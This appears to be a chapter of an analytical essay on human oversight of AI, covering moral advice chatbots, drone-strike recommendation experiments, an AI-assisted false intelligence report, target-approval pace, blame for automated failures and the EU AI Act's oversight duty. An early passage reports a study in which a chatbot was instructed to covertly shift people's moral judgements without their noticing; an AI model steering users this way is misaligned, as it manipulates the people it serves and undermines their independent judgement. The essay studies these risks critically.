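*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, found that advice from a robot or a human shifted moral judgements only temporarily. One cadet wrote of adjusting an answer "to follow the SIEMA’s request of minimizing death" (SIEMA is the study's name for the adviser). The cadet mentions both an instruction and a reason, and it is hard to tell which was the influence.

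People may not notice that a chatbot is steering them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and others with a neutral one. The first chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise that it was trying to persuade them, and found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a supervisor who relies on her own sense of whether an agent is pushing her could miss this kind of influence.

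Such an influence can be unintentional. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If a hospital's doctors routinely discussed hard cases with a chatbot, a software update could shift how they all weigh those cases without any committee approving the change.

### Arguments for both sides

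In 2023, Krügel and colleagues proposed that chatbots should decline to take a moral stance and ideally give the arguments on both sides, and they wanted users to ask for alternative arguments. In an interview with the University of Southern Denmark (2023), Ostermaier advised people who had heard the pros from ChatGPT to ask it for the cons. The advice is sensible, but their experiments did not test it. It also works only if people want to hear the other side, and those who use advice to get out of a dilemma have little reason to ask for opposing arguments.

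Some evidence suggests that people like to be challenged. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people chose which of the three advisers they would rather ask. About 30 per cent chose each of two advisers, while 40 per cent chose the one that argued from their values but recommended the opposite decision. An adviser's reasons seem to affect whether people choose it, even if those reasons add little to the influence of its advice.

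However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from a values questionnaire, so the "opposite" recommendation may sometimes have been what the person wanted to do. The preference also weakened when people imagined using the advisers for new tasks. For those tasks, 12 per cent would not consult any of the advisers, and 38 per cent would not let any act on their behalf.

Questions are another alternative to one-sided advice. *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments on American policy issues with 5,000 participants. In one condition, an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their view. This moderated extreme positions on gun rules related to mental health more than reflective writing did, and more than AI help with grammar or managing emotions. The result is encouraging, but it concerns political opinions, and a moderate opinion isn't necessarily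 better reasoned. Moderation would also be a poor measure for the ward, where the doctor has to give the bed to one patient and has no middle option.

For the bed decision, an agent could present the best case for each patient and recommend neither. The doctor could no longer just accept a recommendation, but she would have more to read, and the agent could still steer her by arguing better for one side. Researchers could test for this steering with the method from 2023. They would build one agent that leans towards the man and another that leans towards the woman, have each argue for both patients, and give them to different groups of doctors. If the two groups still chose differently, the agents would have steered the doctors despite arguing for both sides.

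## Human approval of AI recommendations to use force

A soldier has to know who is in a building before she can judge whether a strike on it is justified. An AI agent can get this wrong, and its mistake may kill civilians unless somebody notices. Many military systems that use AI still leave the final decision to a person, so preventing these deaths depends largely on how often that person would catch the mistake.

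### Enemy or civilian

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated drone missions to test how people respond to AI recommendations about whether to kill. For each of 12 destinations, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

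The robot disagreed with half of each participant's first answers, whether or not they were right, so its opinion was no guide to the correct answer. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been correct. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants couldn't avoid harm by never firing.

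The first experiment had 135 participants, drawn from a university, and the second had 423 Americans who took part online.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Firing decision went against first answer after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

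In the second experiment, participants were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed. However, it disagreed in only half of the 12 missions. Assuming that its agreement had almost no effect, accuracy across all 12 fell by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

Judging roughly from the published figures, people in the first experiment kept about 47 per cent of their right answers when the robot contradicted them, and corrected about 72 per cent of their wrong ones. This assumes that their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed. The same calculation for the second experiment suggests that people kept only 30 per cent of their right answers. That estimate is doubtful, because the calculation also implies that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite.

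Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that people might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. That was a lot to expect, because a good robot would have disagreed almost as often. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time, a robot is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about 38 per cent of missions. That is four or five missions in 12, and participants experienced six disagreements. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believed those ratings had good reason to change her answer when the robot disagreed. The mistake was to believe them without having seen the robot get anything right, and a soldier might make the same mistake if she assumes that her army wouldn't issue a useless system.

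How human the robot seemed hardly mattered. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure projected on a screen. In the second, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a talking machine that had no human features, and 65.1 per cent with a similar machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. None of these agents gave reasons, so the experiments can't show whether explanations would have helped or done more harm. But the text box result shows that a verdict without reasons can be enough to change people's answers, as it was with moral advice from chatbots.

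As a remedy, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their results give some reason to doubt the first idea, because every participant had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke. Thinking first probably did little because they had only a fading memory to go on. Those who kept their answer despite the robot had started out more confident (about 66 out of 100) than those who gave in (49). A reviewer who can look at the original images again should be harder to sway.

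Encouragingly, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so it may be harder for an AI agent to talk people into killing than out of it. A soldier under fire might be more willing to change to "enemy". The researchers stress that the task didn't resemble real targeting, and they recommend repeating it with soldiers, police or emergency medical staff.

Military cadets were more sceptical when *Robots in the moral loop* asked them about moral dilemmas. One wrote of the robot adviser, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness", and another considered it "useful for intel" but not for advice. This kind of scepticism offers little protection against the errors in the drone experiments, because a soldier who distrusts a machine's morals but trusts its facts may still kill civilians it has labelled as fighters.

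### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with the help of AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their article rests on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

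Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account of how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

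One source said that the report "almost started a war". Officials scrutinised it only shortly before the planned operation, when military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. They found that AI had helped to produce the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the operation.

People missed the error twice before someone caught it. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest. The officials who began planning the operation had a harder task, because the report looked like any other. A commander who approved the boarding would have been in the loop by any definition, but she might not have known that there was an AI output to question. An explanation from the chatbot could have helped her only if it had been kept in the rewritten report. A label on the claims that came from a chatbot, with the relevant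 lines of the manifest attached, would at least have shown her what to check.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That is a reasonable guess, but the published accounts don't establish what evidence the analyst saw or why they believed the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it.

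The incident can also be cited in favour of human review, since people did stop the operation. How much credit they deserve depends on why they looked again. If a routine check caught the error, the safeguard worked, although very late, but if somebody just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. The second possibility is a concern because officials told CNN that no single set of rules determines how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source saying there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties.

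### Fifty seconds per target

Two days before CNN's report, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

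These problems need different remedies. More staff would give each reviewer more time, but extra time helps little if she can see only the system's conclusion. A reviewer with enough time and information still needs the authority to reject a recommendation, and superiors who won't punish her for slowing things down.

The journalist Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the AI at first, but eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" while knowing little about why it had flagged the targets (GZERO Media, 2026). This is one man's experience, and he may have been right to accept most of the targets, but he seems to have lacked the information to tell which ones he should have rejected.

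People who review AI recommendations may face a large number of them. Ukraine's Avengers system, for example, searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people still validate the targets. If reviewers worked one at a time, in shifts around the clock, they would have about 50 seconds for each of the 12,000 targets. The piece warns that exhausted analysts may end up approving targets without properly checking them, but it gives no figures for how often this happens in Ukraine.

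If the number of targets is the only obstacle to careful review, an army can pay for more analysts. Spending five minutes on each target would take 1,000 hours of work a week, or about 25 people working 40 hours each. The army might well decide that it has better uses for 25 trained analysts, but a superficial review would then be its choice. It could also have the system recommend fewer targets.

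Ukraine's Octopus drone destroys incoming Russian drones in mid-air without a person approving each interception. Requiring approval for every shot during a mass attack could let through drones that kill people on the ground, and extra staff would not help much if each decision has to take a fraction of a second. Destroying the wrong drone is usually a far smaller mistake than bombing the wrong house, so the case for Octopus doesn't justify strikes on people without human approval of each one.

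The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and software generated hundreds of the strike coordinates, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people worked on the targets in parallel.

On the same day, a missile struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. American military investigators said that US forces had probably carried out the strike. Nobody has established that AI played a part. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI was involved, but it had not released its findings by the September hearing. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had relied on outdated intelligence that did not show the school.

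If that account is correct, a reviewer who checked the coordinates against the same outdated intelligence would have approved them, whether a person or a program had proposed the target. The school had its own website and was active on social media, so someone with a little time and permission to check other sources might have found it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Central Command reviewed targets before the operations, but it is unclear whether anyone started an additional, optional vetting process. Keating writes that Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, has since changed it to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. That change seems useful whatever caused the strike, but rechecking the intelligence may not reveal that it is out of date.

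### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in its current form in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a person to approve every shot. According to the Cipher Brief piece, it permits weapons that select and attack targets under an operator's supervision when a base or vehicle must be defended very quickly, for instance against a mass attack.

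The word "appropriate" makes sense, because an incoming drone and a suspected fighter in an apartment block call for different amounts of judgement. But it also makes violations hard to prove, because an army can argue that 50 seconds was appropriate in the circumstances, and the directive provides no test that would prove it wrong. The rule also concerns weapons, and the chatbot that misread the ship's cargo was not a weapon, though it nearly led to an armed boarding.

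International rules are further behind. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

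Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Existing humanitarian law still applies, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. But no protocol to the convention yet specifies how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

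About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relies on the Guardian, says that Russian objections defeated the negotiating mandate and that the weaker mandate only asks states "to elaborate by consensus". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

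Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and the International Committee of the Red Cross want more than a general requirement of control. Both would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots would also ban those that humans cannot meaningfully control, a test that echoes Article 36's phrase from 2013, while the Red Cross would also ban unpredictable ones. A ban on certain targets is easier to apply than a standard of control, because an inspector can determine what a weapon is designed to attack without judging how much the person who launched it understood at the time.

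Even a strong treaty would not address much of the problem if it covered only weapons that choose and attack targets without further human approval. It would not cover Avengers or the targeter who kept clicking "accept", because a person approves the target in both cases.

### What a last look can catch

The Lantos hearing opened with a case in which a person's judgement prevented a killing. In 2004, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Keating recalls a more famous case from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to alert his superiors after a computerised warning system falsely reported an American missile launch.

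Both cases show what human judgement can do, but people remember them because it worked. Nobody keeps a comparable list of occasions when someone believed a false alarm. Ellison's case involved no AI, and he could see the man's face, which many reviewers cannot. He would have had much less to go on if he had sat at a screen with a label that read "armed men, hostile".

Still, human approval can be useful even if reviewers make many mistakes. Suppose an agent recommends 100 targets and ten are wrong. A reviewer who catches only half the errors prevents five wrongful strikes. She may also reject some lawful targets. A wrongful strike can't be undone, but a commander can usually have a rejected target checked again if the strike can wait.

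This benefit disappears if having a reviewer makes everyone else less careful. Suppose planners, reassured by the human check, accept an agent that gets 20 targets in 100 wrong. The same reviewer catches 10 of those errors and misses the other 10, so as many errors get through as if the better agent had worked without a reviewer. Something like this may have happened with the Chinese ship, where officials could assume that an analyst had already examined the evidence.

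### Supervising the system instead of the strike

Some critics of last-moment approval would put more effort into supervision before and after it. The Cipher Brief piece argues that accountability "cannot rest on an operator's final click under fire". It proposes that an armed force should state, for each type of mission, where people are in, on or out of the loop, why, and what it gives up as a result. Slow, high-stakes decisions would still require individual approval, but defence against a mass drone attack would not.

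One good argument for this is that a reviewer normally checks a target against the rules she has been given, and those rules may be wrong. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out at the hearing that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm in advance, the machine operates within a framework that people set. Mysyshyn similarly said that AI would not correct an assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. A reviewer could examine every recommendation carefully and still approve strikes under an unacceptable rule. The people who wrote the rule had more time to consider it than the reviewer does, and often have more power to change it.

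Mysyshyn wants tests to cover bias, reliability, the protection of civilians, realistic time pressure, and whether operators can interrupt the system. But testing has limits too. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that a small change in a statistical AI system's input can substantially change its output. A system that does well on a thousand test images may therefore fail on another that looks much the same to a person. A reviewer with her own view of the scene can still help in such cases.

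Later audits can reveal patterns that no individual reviewer would see, such as a system that repeatedly mistakes farm vehicles for rocket launchers. But audits come too late for the first victims, and they need reliable records of who was killed. Holbrook and colleagues note that an armed force may count the dead as combatants unless someone proves otherwise. An audit based on such records would make the targeting system look highly accurate, because almost every strike would seem to have hit the enemy.

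Audits also need staff. In May 2026, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which current law doesn't specifically require. Without that information, outsiders can hardly tell whether AI makes strikes on civilians more or less common.

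Anyone who would replace individual approval with testing and audits therefore has to show that the armed force carries out those tests and audits. For strikes on people that don't have to happen within seconds, it is safer to keep individual approval as well as testing and audits. Chapa warned that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct a recommendation afterwards, so a force that relies on audits should avoid systems it cannot audit.

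Armed forces could also settle part of the dispute over approval by testing their reviewers along with the software. During exercises, a force could add targets it knows to be civilian, present all the recommendations at the pace expected in war, and count how many of the civilian targets the reviewers reject. It would also have to include genuine targets, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If reviewers caught nine in ten planted errors with five minutes per target but only two in ten with 50 seconds, a commander would know how many more errors they miss at the faster pace. She could then add reviewers, ask for fewer targets, or stop describing the 50-second check as a safeguard.

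## Responsibility when an AI helps the overseer

If a reviewer with 50 seconds per target approves a strike on civilians, people will probably hold her responsible. Whether they should depends partly on how much the system let her decide. Designers sometimes help overseers by narrowing their choices, such as by blocking actions that the software classifies as dangerous. This can prevent mistakes, but it also removes some of the control that would make the overseer responsible.

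### Ten drones and a shrinking menu

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off with 274 people who oversaw a delivery drone in an online simulation. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying by itself. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, such as landing or flying higher, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one available.

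In the first nine rounds, the right action was always available, so participants with one option could go wrong only by failing to select it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7, along with similar statements about the system and its developer. They also rated whether they had caused the crash and whether they could have foreseen it.

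The table shows how much the answers differed between the four groups. H is the statistic from a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranked answers. Dividing H by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives roughly the share of the variation that the number of options accounts for.

| Measure | H | Share of variation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% | Lower with one option |
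| Having caused the crash | 58.58 | 21% | Lower with one option |
| Foreseeing and understanding the crash | 18.56 | 7% | Lower with one option |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% | One option differed from six |
| The developer's responsibility | | | Not significant |
| Correct decisions in the first nine rounds | 128.88 | 47% | Higher with one option |

People with one option felt much less responsible than everyone else, but having two options rather than six made no significant difference. The health professionals in the triage interviews also did not feel responsible for an agent they could only watch. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change, although they report a significant difference between one option and six. That difference was small, so most of the responsibility that people stopped feeling apparently did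 not pass to the AI or its developer. This resembles a responsibility gap, except that it concerns how responsible people feel.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as the overseer keeps a meaningful choice, but they acknowledge that accuracy improved only when no meaningful choice was left. In the first nine rounds, a person with one option could change the outcome only by making a mistake. People in that group rejected the only available action in 22 of about 700 decisions. If the software is that reliable, employing an overseer to click on its single recommendation doesn't improve safety for a hospital or delivery company, but it does give the organization someone to blame for accidents.

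The experiment doesn't prove that a shorter menu is useless, because the AI removed mainly mistakes that few people would have made. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same participants, reports that the wrong actions left in the two- and four-option menus were those people had chosen most often in a previous study. A system that blocked these common mistakes might improve accuracy and still leave a real choice.

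The earlier paper also found that people with one option felt less autonomous and found their work less meaningful, and that these effects grew over the ten rounds. An overseer who does the job for months might care less and less about doing it well, or might try to regain control by other means. Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers who had to enter information into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the information to change the result. This gave them back some influence, but anyone reviewing a decision later would have struggled to tell who had made it.

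### Feeling responsible for an unavoidable crash

The tenth round makes the ratings harder to interpret, because nobody could have prevented that crash. Participants with several options still felt more responsible for it than participants with one. They did not know that every action would fail, and some looked plausible. They had also made more mistakes in earlier rounds, so they had reason to suspect they had chosen badly again. Participants with one option had seen almost only successes until the AI's only recommendation failed. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of having made mistakes.

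The questions about responsibility are also ambiguous, because people can call a worn tyre responsible for an accident without blaming it. Participants held the AI as responsible as its developer. Faas and colleagues infer from this that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, but participants may have meant only that it helped to cause the crash. The questionnaire also asked participants how far they themselves were to blame and should be punished. Those questions are clearer, but the paper reports no results for them.

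Faas and colleagues worry that overseers who see the AI as a moral agent may assume it has already taken moral considerations into account. They cite Salatino and colleagues' *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) as evidence that an AI's behaviour strongly influences people in morally challenging situations. The two studies support each other on this point, since an overseer already inclined to follow an AI has even less reason to check it if she thinks it has considered the ethics.

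Questionnaires may also capture only part of people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event. According to a summary of *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, a University of East Anglia study, people working with an artificial partner reported feeling less control but showed a stronger sense of agency on an implicit measure. An overseer who says she had no control might still experience the action as partly hers.

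### An AI teammate instead of a colleague

Other experiments seem to contradict the drone study, because working with an AI made people take more responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people, who read about a two-member team that processed bank loan applications. In the story, an audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

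In the fourth study, people who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves 55.6 points of responsibility when their teammate was an AI and 45.3 when it was a colleague. Those who judged another person, Jo, gave Jo 64.1 points when Jo's teammate was an AI and 55.1 when it was a colleague. The difference was smaller in the first study, where people paired with an AI gave themselves 47.8 points and those paired with a colleague gave themselves 40.8. The people paired with an AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

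The results are compatible with the drone study because the comparisons differ. Faas and colleagues compared overseers who had more or less choice, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. In Nyilasy and colleagues' second study, participants thought the human was freer to act than the AI, and this perception statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the extra responsibility they gave the human. In both experiments, people held a human more responsible when the human seemed to have more choice. The evidence on freedom from the loan studies is correlational, but Faas and colleagues changed the number of options directly.

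A weakness of the loan studies is that participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members. Participants who blamed the bank or the software company could not say so, and those who thought a machine cannot be responsible had to give the points to the human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, examines this problem by comparing how people assign fault before and after they lose the option of assigning it to the AI. It also cites conflicting results from research on cars. In one experiment, people blamed the automated driver less when both it and a human driver had erred, while in another they blamed automated drivers more.

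### Feeling responsible, being blamed and deserving blame

None of these ratings shows who deserves blame. A person can feel responsible without having done anything wrong, and others can blame her because they don't know what happened. She deserves blame only if she contributed to the harm and had the knowledge and freedom that Matthias requires.

*Diffused responsibility* describes a clinician whose AI system recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy for a cancer patient. The patient's general health makes surgery risky, and the operation causes serious harm. In one version, the clinician disagrees with the recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right before.

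Suppose she feels no responsibility because she thinks the system made the decision. The family knows only that a computer recommended the operation, and blames the software company. She still deserves some of the blame, because she saw a reason against surgery and could have refused. The system's good record makes her mistake more understandable, but she can't tell from it whether this patient is an exception.

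Suppose instead that the file left out the condition that made surgery dangerous, and she had no way to find out. She feels terrible, and the hospital blames her because she made the final decision, but this time she deserves no blame. In both versions, the hospital would reach the wrong answer if it relied on a survey of her feelings or a survey of the family.

Feelings still matter because they can change what people do. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Since participants chose whether to involve the AI, it may not have caused the difference. But people with a more generous disposition were especially likely to use it, so selfish people preferring the AI can't easily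 explain the result. Some of the more generous people may have wanted to keep the money without feeling selfish.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though that person had limited control over it. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

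One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. Without those readings, the autopilot stopped working and left the pilots to fly the plane in a mode that no longer prevented a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

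The stall warning then became misleading. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The pilots also couldn't feel each other's inputs through the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

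French investigators identified the frozen tubes, the system's feedback and the pilots' training as factors, along with the crew's mistakes. American news reports concentrated on the crew. They gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the tubes, but not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they steer. The autopilot had worked correctly by certification standards, because it had given the pilots the required time to take over. Elish therefore argues that the human was the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

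The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish grants that at first they should have had enough knowledge and time to correct it. They probably deserved some blame, but the coverage also put on them much of the blame that belonged to the people who designed, maintained and certified the system. Her argument about this crash is persuasive, but a few famous accidents can't establish how often operators become crumple zones. The loan studies offer some support, since people held a human more responsible when their teammate was an AI, even though they had no evidence that the human was at fault.

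*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends drugs a patient should not take. The nurse whose job is to check its advice gets the blame for missing the error. How fair this is depends on whether she could reasonably have caught it. She could have with ten minutes and the patient's records, but not if she had to approve a recommendation every few seconds. The drone overseer with one option is in an even worse position, because she could be blamed for approving an action when she had no workable alternative.

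### Grounds to intervene, or proof of a warning

Explanations could make crumple zones less common. If the chatbot tells the nurse that it recommended a drug because the patient has no kidney disease, she can check his file and see that he does. She then has a reason to stop the prescription, and if she ignores it, she deserves more of the blame. On this argument, an explanation brings the three kinds of responsibility closer together, because she knows why the decision is hers, others can see what she knew, and she has the information she needs to prevent the harm.

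The opposing argument is that the explanation may shift blame from others to the nurse without giving her a realistic chance to prevent the error. If she approved the drug after five seconds, with 30 patients waiting, the hospital can still show that the words "no kidney disease" were on her screen. An investigator who might otherwise have asked why the chatbot had the wrong information would now naturally ask why she didn't read the screen.

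The first argument works only for explanations that people can easily check, like the paths through the mazes. An explanation also doesn't help someone who can't act on it. In the drone experiment, an overseer with only one option might have understood more if she had been told why the other five were unsafe, but she still couldn't have chosen any of them.

Elish's counterexample gives some support to the second argument. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses when technicians quickly entered an incorrect series of commands. The machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so they gave it again. The technicians largely escaped blame, and a newspaper headline attributed the error to a computer mistake. Elish notes that only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians to the malfunction. An obscure technical explanation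 on the screen might have made them much easier to blame without helping them stop the overdoses. However, the lack of warning was not their only protection from blame, because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested whether explanations change whom people blame. In their first study, 209 people read about a company whose AI rejected a job applicant named Taylor. Depending on the version, the AI gave no reason, said that she lacked experience, or said that it rejected her because she was a woman. The explanation about experience had no significant effect on blame for the AI, its developer or the company. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the AI.

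In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI classed Taylor as a non-critical patient despite symptoms of a heart attack. People again blamed the developer and the hospital more when the AI gave her sex as the reason than when it gave an ordinary medical reason. Lima and colleagues also mention earlier research in which a machine's explanation of its mistake reduced the blame on its users. So an explanation doesn't always increase the blame on humans, and its content may matter more than whether one is given.

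But these studies only partly address the worry about the nurse. The "users" in the stories were a company and a hospital, not an individual employee with too little time. Nobody in the stories had read the explanation and let the decision go ahead. The researchers planned the first study to detect only moderate or large effects, so it could have missed a small one. A better test would describe the same fatal prescription to everyone, and vary whether the nurse had received an explanation and whether she had five seconds or ten minutes to read it. If an explanation she had only five seconds to read made people blame the nurse more, the worry would be justified.

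One remedy could be to give fuller explanations instead of fewer. On Flight 447, the stall warnings alone make the pilots look careless, but a fuller account shows that the warnings stopped when the danger was greatest and returned when a pilot did the right thing. A hospital could likewise record how long the nurse had, how many other patients were waiting, and whether she could reject the recommendation or call someone for help. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend clearly documenting how teams reach decisions, so that people judge each member's responsibility by the control they had. The nurse should also be able to record, before anything goes wrong, that she doesn't have enough time to check what she is approving. If the hospital then keeps the same pace, the record will show that it was warned too.

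## The EU's legal duty of human oversight

Hospitals in the European Union will soon have a legal duty to give people like this nurse the training and authority to overrule AI systems. The duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act divides its detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems between two organisations. The provider is usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the hospital. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as targeting software.

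### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which ones to set up, or both. The overseer must be able to do five things.

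| Under Article 14, the overseer can | On the ward, for example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly | The doctor knows that the program learned mostly from patients under 60 |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may believe the screen over a more reliable paper chart |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "70 per cent" is an estimate of survival, not of who deserves the bed |
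| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can give the bed to the other patient |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can switch the program off without leaving patients unattended |

The provider has to make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't specify how many mistakes an overseer must catch, so a system might formally comply even if its overseers let most errors through. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and an authority could read this as requiring the provider to have evidence from tests with real users.

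The article names automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants often gave in to the robot even though it had warned them that it could make mistakes. A warning in the manual might satisfy this requirement, but linking each estimate to the reading behind it would probably protect patients better.

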